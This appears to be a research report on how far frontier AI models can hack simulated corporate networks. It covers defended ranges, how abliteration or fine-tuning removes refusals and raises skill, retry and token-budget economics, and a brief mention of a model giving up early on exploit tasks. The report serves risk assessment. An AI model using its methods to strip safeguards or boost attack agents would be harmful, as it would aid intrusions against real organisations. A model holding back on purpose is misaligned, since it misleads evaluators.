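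AISI had to switch off a standard group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place from 10 to 13 November. Both gaps made the network easier to attack than a perfectly maintained one. Many real companies are further behind with their updates, so the missing updates matter less for judging the danger to an average company than for judging whether the target was fully hardened.

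AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the right way to find out what they can do but overstates what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on higher-risk help and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users. The result is most relevant to anyone who has access to a version like that, steals the weights or finds a way past the safeguards. The safeguards lower the risk but don't remove it, since the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign and the Taiwanese case got past models' refusals.

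A purpose-built simulation also differs from a network that has grown over twenty years. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and keeps everything on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. An attacker in a real company could look for careless employees, forgotten servers and old accounts that nobody closed, but would also have to work through far more systems, many of them irrelevant. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The extra weaknesses probably matter more in a badly run company, while a large, well-run one might be considerably harder to attack than Zero Energy.

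Other conditions made the test harder than it would be for a real attacker. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download tools. In an earlier comparison of two ranges, AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Nobody helped the models during the Zero Energy runs either. AISI believes a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, but it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

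AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of what the models can do on Zero Energy, where their record is already perfect and better tools could only make the attacks faster or cheaper. It's less clear that the result sets a minimum for real networks, because a model that succeeds every time on an unwatched network could fail most of the time on one where defenders are looking for it.

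The models also only had to take control and recover one secret. They didn't have to stay in the network unnoticed or disrupt the company's work.

### Ranges with defenders

Published tests provide some evidence of how defending a network affects an attack, though they used weaker attackers than the Astra models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) compared the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defending agents could make the machines' settings more secure, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

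The attacking agent achieved between 41 and 100 per cent of its objectives without defenders, depending on the set of networks, and between 0 and 55 per cent with them. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defence reduced the attacker's success from 100 per cent to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an agent did. The defence of a simulated company was less successful, slowing the attacker to a third of its speed without defenders and reducing the number of machines it took by 45 per cent.

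A smaller defending model did worse in the company scenario. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had and removed some malicious software, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the systems it was defending. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had without any defence. Even fast detection may therefore achieve little if the defender responds badly.

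These results show that a model's success on an undefended range can greatly overstate its success on a defended one. The results probably also overstate how well defence would work in practice. In one arrangement, a defending agent had full control of every machine on the network, but a real security team can't change every setting at once without stopping other people's work. The tests on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, so a patient attacker might have done better. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also have an interest in showing that AI defenders work and that ordinary ranges are out of date, because most of them work for a security company or a cyber range provider, and the small defending model carries the security company's name.

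Part of the success also came from making the machines harder to break into, rather than from catching intruders. Zero Energy's designers had already hardened the network before the attack began, so adding defenders there might help less than it did on networks full of easy weaknesses. But it might help more if the Astra models' long series of experiments would have alerted anyone watching.

The evidence on whether models can avoid detection is mixed. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in March 2026 NCSC considered models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* found in June that agents could alter their malicious code to get past protections on individual machines, but still left warning signs. These findings suggest that monitoring could still stop many automated attacks, but they don't show how often it would stop an attacker as fast and persistent as GPT-6.2 Astra.

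## What fine-tuning changes: willingness and skill

The tests described so far measured models more or less as their developers had trained them, in some cases with safeguards switched off. An attacker who has a model's weights can train it further, which could make it more willing to help with an attack or better at carrying one out. A thorough test of the original model's ability already shows the danger if further training only makes the model more willing, but understates it if the training makes the model more skilled.

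### How refusals hide skill

Suppose a model attempts 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, refuses the rest, and solves half of those it attempts. It scores 20 per cent. If fine-tuning removes the refusals and changes nothing else, the model will solve about half of all the tasks and score 50 per cent, although it has learned nothing about hacking. In general,

score = w × s

where w is the share of tasks the model attempts and s is its success rate on those tasks. A rise in either raises the score, so the score alone can't show which one changed. The example assumes that the tasks the model refuses are no harder than the others.

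Removing refusals from a model that refuses 10 per cent of tasks can raise its score by at most 10 points, even if it then solves every task it used to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a network-defence contest and found that an open model refused 6.6 per cent of the time and the most cautious model 19.5 per cent. Removing the open model's refusals could therefore raise its score on such requests by at most 6.6 points. Models probably refuse openly criminal requests far more often, so removing refusals may help a criminal much more than test scores suggest.

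Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, asked three sizes of the same coding model to put a common type of flaw into safe programs. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, refused every time, so an ordinary test would have given it a score of zero. After abliteration, which edits a model's parameters to remove its refusals, it succeeded in 88 to 97 per cent of cases. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, had almost never refused, and after the same edit it succeeded in only 25 to 48 per cent of cases. Removing refusals let the large model use a skill it already had, but didn't give that skill to the small one. Adding a flaw to a program is much easier than exploiting one in somebody else's, so these percentages don't show how often the models would succeed at hacking.

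An experiment can separate willingness from skill by testing three versions of a model: the original, one with only its refusals removed, and one trained on hacking. The gap between the first and second versions measures willingness, and the gap between the second and third measures skill if the test conditions stay the same. Researchers also need to read the records of the attempts, because a model can hold back without refusing, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it gave up early on ExploitGym tasks.

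David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, set stricter conditions. They would blame safety training for a gap only if all of the following held:

- the less restricted version solves more security tasks;
- the original refuses or holds back more often;
- the original falls behind at steps specific to security work, and not just in planning or using tools;
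- the two versions show no similar gap on ordinary programming.

Researchers compared four open-weight models with versions that other people had modified to refuse less, in 1,500 runs on 30 small security tasks. The modified version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 14.0 per cent and the original 0.7 per cent. The original never refused, so the gap doesn't show that refusals were hiding its skill. The modified version was also much better at ordinary programming. The modified versions of two other models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1, did no better than the originals. The modified Llama solved nothing, mostly because it couldn't use the tools properly.

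*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), a later comparison using newer DeepSeek and GLM models, from two Chinese developers, was also inconclusive. It found no clear difference between the original and modified versions in three of its four main comparisons. In the fourth, which tested GLM on 120 CyberGym tasks, the modified version solved 36 and the original 22. But when outside providers ran versions of the same models on those tasks, with different software and possibly different weights, the original solved 69 and the modified version 56. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the original models, though the excerpts omitted most of the messages.

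Refusals probably hide little of what open-weight models can do on authorised tests like these. Modifying a model to remove its refusals can also improve or damage its other abilities, so the modified model may differ from the original in skill as well as willingness.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most thorough attempt to separate the two effects came from OpenAI in August 2025, as it prepared to release an open-weight model called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

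The study's hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning (RL), the ability to collect suitable training tasks, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. Few criminals fit this description, but it suits a worst-case study because if this attacker gains little, a weaker one should gain less.

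Wallace and colleagues first used RL to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. To improve its hacking, they then trained it with RL on 264 CTF challenges, mostly at high-school and university level. The model could run commands and search the web, but they blocked pages containing solutions.

The researchers kept the professional-level CTF challenges out of training and saved them for the final test. They used Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, to decide when to stop training. They used five small simulated networks, four of them rated easy, to test whether the model could chain steps together. For comparison, they ran o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold for hacking.

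The hacking-trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the error bars. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 on the CTF tests. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues then tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, having it choose the best of several possible next actions, and letting it retry. They report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. Enough retries would help, but they estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges, which is probably too many for an attack on a live system.

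Wallace and colleagues give two main reasons for the small gain. First, the original gpt-oss didn't refuse any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Second, most failures came from weak general agent skills: the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and dropped promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such skills, so the researchers weren't surprised that extra practice at hacking changed little. Web access didn't help much, since the trained model didn't try to search in 74 per cent of its attempts. The same approach produced much larger gains in biology, where the original model had refused many questions and searching was more useful.

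The study is good evidence that refusals were not hiding much hacking skill in gpt-oss, but weaker evidence that training can't add skill. The results were within the error bars, so training may have produced a modest gain or none. The simulated networks were so hard that a model whose chance of success rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would most likely still have scored zero. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no real zero-days, and that their scaffolds were simple. They worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and their results contributed to its decision to do so.

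Refusals also mattered less in the tests than they would in a real attack. The tests were capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, which gpt-oss would attempt even before the extra training, but it refused unsafe requests until that training removed the refusals. The training could therefore have made the model much more useful to an attacker without raising its CTF score.

The general approach has since gained support from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which calls testing a model after hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

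### CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero

Two other studies found much larger gains. In both, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), from Amazon and Monash University, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on examples of solved CTF challenges. Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* used only 486 successful attempts by two stronger open-weight models at 274 challenges. *Cyber-Zero* used 9,464 synthetic attempts, which a language model invented from published solutions without running the commands on a real computer.

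Both studies used supervised fine-tuning and removed overlaps between the training material and the three test sets. InterCode-CTF has high-school challenges, NYU CTF Bench has university ones, and Cybench has professional ones. The table gives the percentage of challenges each model solved.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Original Qwen3 | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
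| InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | 8 billion | 41.8 | 53.8 | 64.8 |
| | 14 billion | 60.4 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| | 32 billion | 65.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | 8 billion | 1.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| | 14 billion | 2.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| | 32 billion | 4.7 | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 8 billion | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | 14 billion | 12.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| | 32 billion | 5.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
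| All 323 tasks | 8 billion | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| | 14 billion | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| | 32 billion | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

Every model improved on every test, which would be very unlikely if the training had no effect. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages correspond to 71 solved tasks before training, 103 after CTF-Dojo and 108 after Cyber-Zero. Of the 32 additional tasks solved after CTF-Dojo, 16 were at high-school level, 11 at university level and 5 at professional level.

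A gain of five tasks is weak evidence by itself. In the most favourable case, the trained model still solved the original two Cybench tasks and five new ones, so all five changes were gains. If training made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go the same way about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Similar improvements in the other models make chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the gain on professional tasks is very uncertain.

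Neither study compared its trained models with a version that had only had its refusals removed, so the results don't strictly separate willingness from skill. But a drop in refusals is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The original 32-billion-parameter model solved about two-thirds of the high-school tasks, so it was already willing to attempt CTF challenges. In CTF-Dojo, its score also rose steadily with the number of training examples. If training had only made the model more willing, the score would more likely have jumped early and then levelled off.

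The skill it gained may not have been specific to hacking, however. Cyber-Zero also included a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering. This model solved nothing at first because it failed to follow the test's instructions, but it solved 16.7 per cent after the hacking training. After training on the same examples, a related model of the same size without the software training went from 10.8 to 16.8 per cent. The two ended up almost level, so roughly two-thirds of the software model's apparent gain was probably it recovering an ability that its software training had damaged.

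### Larger models in 2026

Later models have overtaken every model in these three studies. The best fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored lower than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, which scored 37.2 per cent on the same tasks. The 2025 results can't show whether training would do as much for a model that is already good at hacking.

In *CyberFactory* (August 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a much stronger model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, on successful attempts by another open-weight model, GLM 5.2. Qwen's CyberGym score rose from 29.6 to 58.1 per cent with the same scaffold, tools and one-hour limit. GLM 5.2 scored 43.3 per cent. A fine-tuned model can outscore the model it learned from partly because it trains only on that model's successes.

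Training also made the model check its results more systematically before submitting them, and the share of runs with five or more submissions fell from 10.4 to 2.0 per cent. These habits may explain some of the gain. But Yang and colleagues also gave GLM 5.2 written guidance that produced similar habits in nearly all its runs, and its score rose only to 46.5 per cent. The comparison is rough, because GLM 5.2 had only a quarter of the time when it used the guidance. Still, the comparison suggests that better habits may not explain all of Qwen 3.5's 28.5-point gain.

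Contamination could explain part of the gain, because Yang and colleagues took some of their training tasks from the same public collections of software flaws that CyberGym uses. CyberGym tests only whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, so the result doesn't show that training made the model better at finding flaws or taking over systems.

*CyberForge* (2026) gives a clearer example of a gain from better habits, in a smaller model with 12 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model often edited code repeatedly without checking whether the edits worked. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks on which it completed a cycle of editing and checking from 20.7 to 82.7 per cent. Its success rate once it reached the checking stage hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from reaching that stage more often.

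Small teams now report far larger training sets. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven people fine-tuned three open-weight models on about 164,000 attempts and improved the models' scores on CyberGym and CTF tasks.

### Why the results differ

OpenAI's study and the two Qwen3 studies differ in the difficulty of their tests, the models' earlier training and starting ability, and the amount of training data. No experiment has varied these one at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess. Some explanations still fit the evidence much better than others.

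Test difficulty almost certainly explains some of the difference. OpenAI's final CTF test had only professional-level challenges, whereas half of the extra tasks that the largest model solved after CTF-Dojo training were at high-school level. If Zhuo and colleagues had tested that model only on Cybench, they would have reported that it solved five more tasks out of 40, with a wide margin of error. That result would look closer to OpenAI's than the reported rise from 22.0 to 31.9 per cent does.

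Percentage-point gains can also mislead when tests differ in difficulty. Cyber-Zero raised the largest Qwen3 model's score on the university tasks by 8.8 points, while CyberFactory raised Qwen 3.5's score on CyberGym by 28.5. But the odds of success (successes per failure) roughly tripled in both cases, from 0.05 to 0.16 on the university tasks and from 0.42 to 1.39 on CyberGym. A similar increase in odds adds fewer points on a test where the model nearly always fails than on one where it succeeds about half the time.

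Wallace and colleagues favour earlier training as the explanation, and some independent evidence supports it. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on a stronger model's successes, broadly as CTF-Dojo did with Qwen3, but saw no improvement. This suggests that the difference in results came more from the models or the tests than from the choice between RL and supervised fine-tuning. Cyber-Zero used the same examples to train three models of about 32 billion parameters with different training histories. Their average scores rose by 11.4, 4.6 and 13.6 points, so a model's history clearly affects how much it gains. The largest gain again went to a model trained for software engineering, which had started well behind related models.

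gpt-oss may have gained little because it already had good agent skills, but this is less certain. Wallace and colleagues found that weak agent skills caused most of its failures, so those skills could still have improved a lot. They may be right that OpenAI's earlier large-scale RL had already taught the model most of what such training could teach it. But they may also have used too few tasks, or tasks that didn't exercise the skills it lacked. To find out, researchers would have to give the same hacking training to versions of one model with different amounts of general agent training, which none of these studies did.

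The evidence is against the theory that, as a general rule, models that start out stronger gain less from fine-tuning because they have less left to learn. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest and most capable model gained the most from both sets of examples, and CyberFactory found a large gain in a model more than ten times that size. The theory could still hold for particular skills, or for models already close to the best available. None of these studies fine-tuned a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

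A lack of data can't fully explain OpenAI's result, because CTF-Dojo got a clear gain from 486 examples. Wei and colleagues at Princeton also improved a model by training it on its own successes. More data helped within the Qwen3 studies, but not in proportion. Cyber-Zero used nearly 20 times as many examples as CTF-Dojo, yet the 32-billion-parameter model solved only five more tasks. Extra examples may have had diminishing returns, or invented attempts may teach less than real ones. The smallest model benefited more from the larger set, gaining 9.9 points compared with 5.6 from the smaller one.

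The number of examples is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 264 challenges, since in RL a model can attempt each challenge many times. The range of skills trained may matter more than either number. OpenAI's set had many cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by training a model on recently discovered flaws in real software.

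## Training compared with more attempts and better tools

An attacker can get more from a model by fine-tuning it, or can spend the same money on more attempts, longer attempts or a better scaffold. Fine-tuning adds to the danger only where it achieves something these alternatives can't achieve as cheaply. Few studies compare the options directly, and the comparison depends heavily on whether an attacker can fail against the target and start again.

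### Elicitation and new skill

Better tools, clearer instructions, more time and more attempts are forms of elicitation, because they bring out ability that a model already has. Teaching a new skill changes the model so that it can do something it previously couldn't do with any amount of help.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills or elicit ones it already has. The 12-billion-parameter model in the CyberForge study improved mainly by learning to check its own edits, which looks more like elicitation than a new skill.

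Researchers can in principle test whether fine-tuning added a skill or only made an existing one more reliable by giving the original model many attempts. If the fine-tuned model solves tasks that the original never solves, training has probably added a skill. If the original solves the same tasks occasionally, training has only reduced the number of attempts an attacker needs. But it is hard to establish that the original would never solve a task. A model that succeeds 22 per cent of the time will still fail twelve times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so twelve failures don't show that a skill is missing.

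### Calculating pass@k

To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, researchers usually run each task more than k times and count the successes. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success.

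If a model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25 per cent. There are 495 ways to choose four of the twelve runs, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75 per cent. Allowing four attempts instead of one roughly triples the score without any change to the model.

The estimate is unreliable for a single task when k is close to n. If only nine of the recorded runs failed, any ten of them must include a success, so the formula gives a pass@10 of exactly 100 per cent. But a model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

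Researchers then average the results over many tasks, which hides how the successes are spread and therefore how much retries would help. One model might solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never, while another solves every task half the time. Both would have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With four attempts per task, the first model would still score 50 per cent, while the second would score 94.

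*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* therefore splits progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how little text it needs to solve them. On 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, newer models improved on all three. The gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

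### What eight GPU-hours can buy

In May 2025, Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget and without outside help, such as hints from a person or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and tried five kinds of improvement:

- repeating the whole attempt from scratch;
- allowing more rounds of commands within an attempt;
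- having the model revise its own instructions after each failure;
- training the model on its own successes;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning how it plans and uses its tools.

The budget was 8 GPU-hours (eight hours on one high-end AI chip), which cost less than $36. The final test had 36 high-school challenges, which the team kept separate from the 54 it used for practice. The original agent solved 58 per cent of the test challenges in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised this to at least 81 per cent, which is about eight more challenges and a relative increase of more than 40 per cent.

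This comparison is between a single attempt and a method that allows many, so it doesn't show that the model itself became 40 per cent better. It does show what an attacker who can retry would gain. A single test, with its result of 58 per cent, would have greatly underestimated what the agent could do for about the price of a restaurant meal.

Revising the instructions was the most cost-effective method. Revised attempts did better than plain repeats, even though the budget covered at most 15 of them, compared with up to 33 repeats. In a plain repeat, the model may make the same mistake again, while a revised attempt gives it some information about what went wrong. Pass@k therefore isn't an upper limit on what retries can achieve, because it only covers attempts in which the model learns nothing from its earlier failures.

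Training also helped, although the model learned from only 33 successful attempts, all of them its own. The trained model beat the original on the test challenges with one attempt and with several. But when the team trained it for longer, its attempts became less varied. It got better at solving the practice challenges in one attempt, but worse at solving challenges when it had many attempts.

A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose the original model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt. Training turns it into a model that always solves 60 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest. The trained model is well ahead with one attempt per task, but with two attempts the original solves 64 per cent on average and overtakes it.

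Training also used most of the study's compute budget, with 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours going to collecting the successes, training the model and testing it. That left enough for at most three attempts per challenge. Allowing more rounds of commands used much less compute but stopped helping after about 2.5 GPU-hours, partly because the agent tended to get stuck repeating the same command. Redesigning the workflow produced better agents overall, though performance rose and fell sharply during the process.

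These costs make training look worse than it might be for a large criminal operation, because the study counts the full cost of training against just 36 challenges. An attacker pays for training once and can then use the model on any number of targets. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and training raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent. The expected cost of a success falls from $10 to $5, so a $10,000 training run pays for itself after 2,000 successes. An attacker with only a few targets would spend less by retrying with the original model.

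The study is good evidence that small budgets matter, but weaker evidence about which method would work best today. It tested one old model on easy challenges, and a model that already checks its work and changes course might gain less from revised instructions. Wei and colleagues also point out that attackers could use stronger methods than theirs, including reinforcement learning.

### Why checkable success matters

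Retrying a task and training a model on its own successes both need a verifier to identify the attempts that worked. Hacking tasks often have one, which is half of Wei and colleagues' argument that hacking suits self-improvement.

A slightly unreliable check would ruin the method for hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the check wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the failures. Of every 100 attempts, it accepts one real success and about five failures. An attacker who stops at the first accepted attempt will usually have a failed one, and a model trained on the accepted attempts will learn mostly from failures. A hidden flag makes false successes practically impossible.

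The other half of the argument is that attackers can justify a large computing bill if they have a good chance of being paid. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year.

The argument is convincing for tasks with a clear end point, but "self-improvement" may suggest more than the experiment showed. The model trained for one round on its own successes. The 21 practice challenges it failed provided no training data, and nobody tested whether a second round would help. A model that keeps training on its own successes could also keep losing variety, which would make new kinds of success rarer.

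### Targets that remember failures

Even with a reliable check, an attacker can't always start again. Wei and colleagues call a target "non-stateful" if the attacker can reset it and "stateful" if failed attempts permanently change it.

How much retries help against a stateful target depends on how likely a failure is to end the attack. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. If the attempts are otherwise independent and the attacker keeps trying, the chance of eventually succeeding is

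p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Eventual success if p is 10% | Eventual success if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (freely retryable) | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% | 90% |
| 20% | 36% | 68% |
| 100% (one attempt only) | 10% | 30% |

If training or a better scaffold raises the success rate of a single attempt from 10 to 30 per cent, an attacker who can retry freely saves time and money but gets the same result in the end. The same improvement triples the chance of success against a target that allows only one attempt, so the case for fine-tuning is strongest when the attacker can't easily retry.

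gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of OpenAI's professional CTF challenges. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many in a closed environment, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. At $10 per attempt, which is probably too high for a model of that size, 367 attempts would cost less than $4,000.

Even if each attempt on a live system had only a 1 per cent chance of being noticed, an attacker would have less than a 3 per cent chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed. The figure of 367 is extrapolated from far fewer attempts, so the true number could be quite different, but it would have to be far smaller to change this conclusion.

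The distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. First, much of the work in an attack doesn't touch the victim's systems. An attacker can look for a flaw in a copy of a program and test the exploit there, failing hundreds of times in private, before using it once on the real target. Second, a criminal who doesn't care whom they rob can move on to another victim instead of retrying the same one. The criminal whose agent scanned 460 targets broke into only three organisations, but three may have been enough.

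### Larger token budgets

An attacker can also let a single attempt run for longer. Testers usually limit the length of an attempt with a token budget. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models failed about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. An average run with the larger budget cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

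Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took many more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5 per cent with 2 million tokens to 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of 25 points from 25 times as many tokens. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, or about $250 a run at the same price per token.

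*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that tests several stages of work on software flaws, found diminishing returns from larger budgets, but its results are also consistent with a constant gain each time the budget doubles. Agents improved a lot when their time limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes and less when it rose from 60 to 90, but the first increase doubled the time and the second added only half as much again.

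*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that all ten models tested on AISI's CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A model counted as improving if a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point, which is a low bar. The models could also submit several answers and learn whether each was right. Some of the gain from longer attempts therefore came from retrying, and an attacker wouldn't have that benefit against a target that keeps track of failed attempts.

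AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best models' 80 per cent time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it probably extrapolates beyond any task the models attempted. When AISI described its task suite in May, the longest task took a human expert 12 hours.

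The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, although the earlier estimate covers a somewhat different period. The trend is probably steeper with more tokens because longer tasks need more of them, so a fixed limit first cuts off the hardest tasks, which only newer models could have solved.

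The gains still vary a lot between models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models up to $2.10 for each attempt at the professional CTF tasks in Cybench. They then rescored the same runs, counting any success that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The higher limit raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 18.8 percentage points and that of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, by 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had already solved 91.5 per cent of the challenges within the lower limit.

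DeepSeek's model reached 86 per cent without any extra training, but it used its tools about 145 times per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. A weaker model can evidently make up for some of its lack of skill by using its tools more. This has little downside on the attacker's own computer, but on a guarded network every additional command gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on a defensive task, investigating recorded attacks. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score on this task by less than one point, but GPT-5.5 gained more from extra money here than on the hacking challenges. Some models could also earn half of the defensive points without looking at the evidence. The test is therefore a poor basis for judging whether larger budgets generally favour attackers.

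The largest change in the researchers' results came after OpenAI verified their account, and was unrelated to budgets. Before verification, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at the hacking challenges and scored 9.4 per cent. Afterwards it scored 87.2 per cent. Other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, but refusals clearly accounted for most of the low score.

How an attacker divides a token budget also matters. On five benchmarks outside hacking, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten attempts did better on average, but their advantage was smaller for newer models, and a few of the newest did better with one long attempt. If the same is true of hacking, pass@k over short attempts will increasingly understate what the best models can do.

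### What a capability ceiling can mean

These results make it hard to state a ceiling on what a model can do. A developer who reports that a model failed a test has shown only that it failed with a particular budget, scaffold and number of attempts. If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound. A score that has stopped rising over a wide range of budgets is stronger evidence of a ceiling, but a better scaffold might still raise it.

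A ceiling can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If token prices fall tenfold, an attempt that cost $1,000 will cost $100, and more people will be able to afford it. A safety rating therefore needs an assumption about how much an attacker would spend, and the developer should revisit that assumption as prices fall.

More computing helps most where an agent can test its work. AISI found that it helped very little on a set of medical questions, so a large enough budget won't necessarily make every model capable of every task. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, and nobody has shown that it would have succeeded with a larger budget.

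The most informative comparison for fine-tuning would plot the success rates of the original and fine-tuned models over the same wide range of budgets. If the fine-tuned model does with 1 million tokens what the original does with 10 million, and both then level off at the same success rate, training has reduced the tokens that attacks need without making harder attacks possible. If the fine-tuned model stays ahead after both have levelled off, it can do something that the original couldn't do at any tested budget. Wei and colleagues' results come closest to this comparison, but they cover only small numbers of attempts by a model that is now two years old.

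## Hacking skill from developers' large-scale training

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far were small and used models well behind the best. The big jumps in hacking skill in 2026 came from developers' own training, which costs far more and teaches a model many things at once. There are two main explanations for these jumps. One is that hacking skill is a by-product of getting better at coding, reasoning and persisting with long tasks. The other is that developers train for it by giving their models hacking tasks to practise on.

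If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, a model that never practised hacking should still get better at it as its general ability grows, and two models with similar general ability should be about equally good at it. If the skill comes from practising hacking in training, a model that practised should hack better than one with similar general ability that didn't, and its gains should be largest on tasks like the ones it practised. Both explanations could be partly true, and the balance could differ between finding flaws and exploiting them.

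### The case for a by-product

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it described the model's hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

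The jump they describe was very large. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A general improvement could have caused this, because an exploit usually takes several steps that all have to work. But so could practice at writing exploits, so the size of the jump doesn't favour either explanation. The word "explicitly" rules out a deliberate effort to teach these skills, but it may not rule out including a few security problems among thousands of coding tasks.

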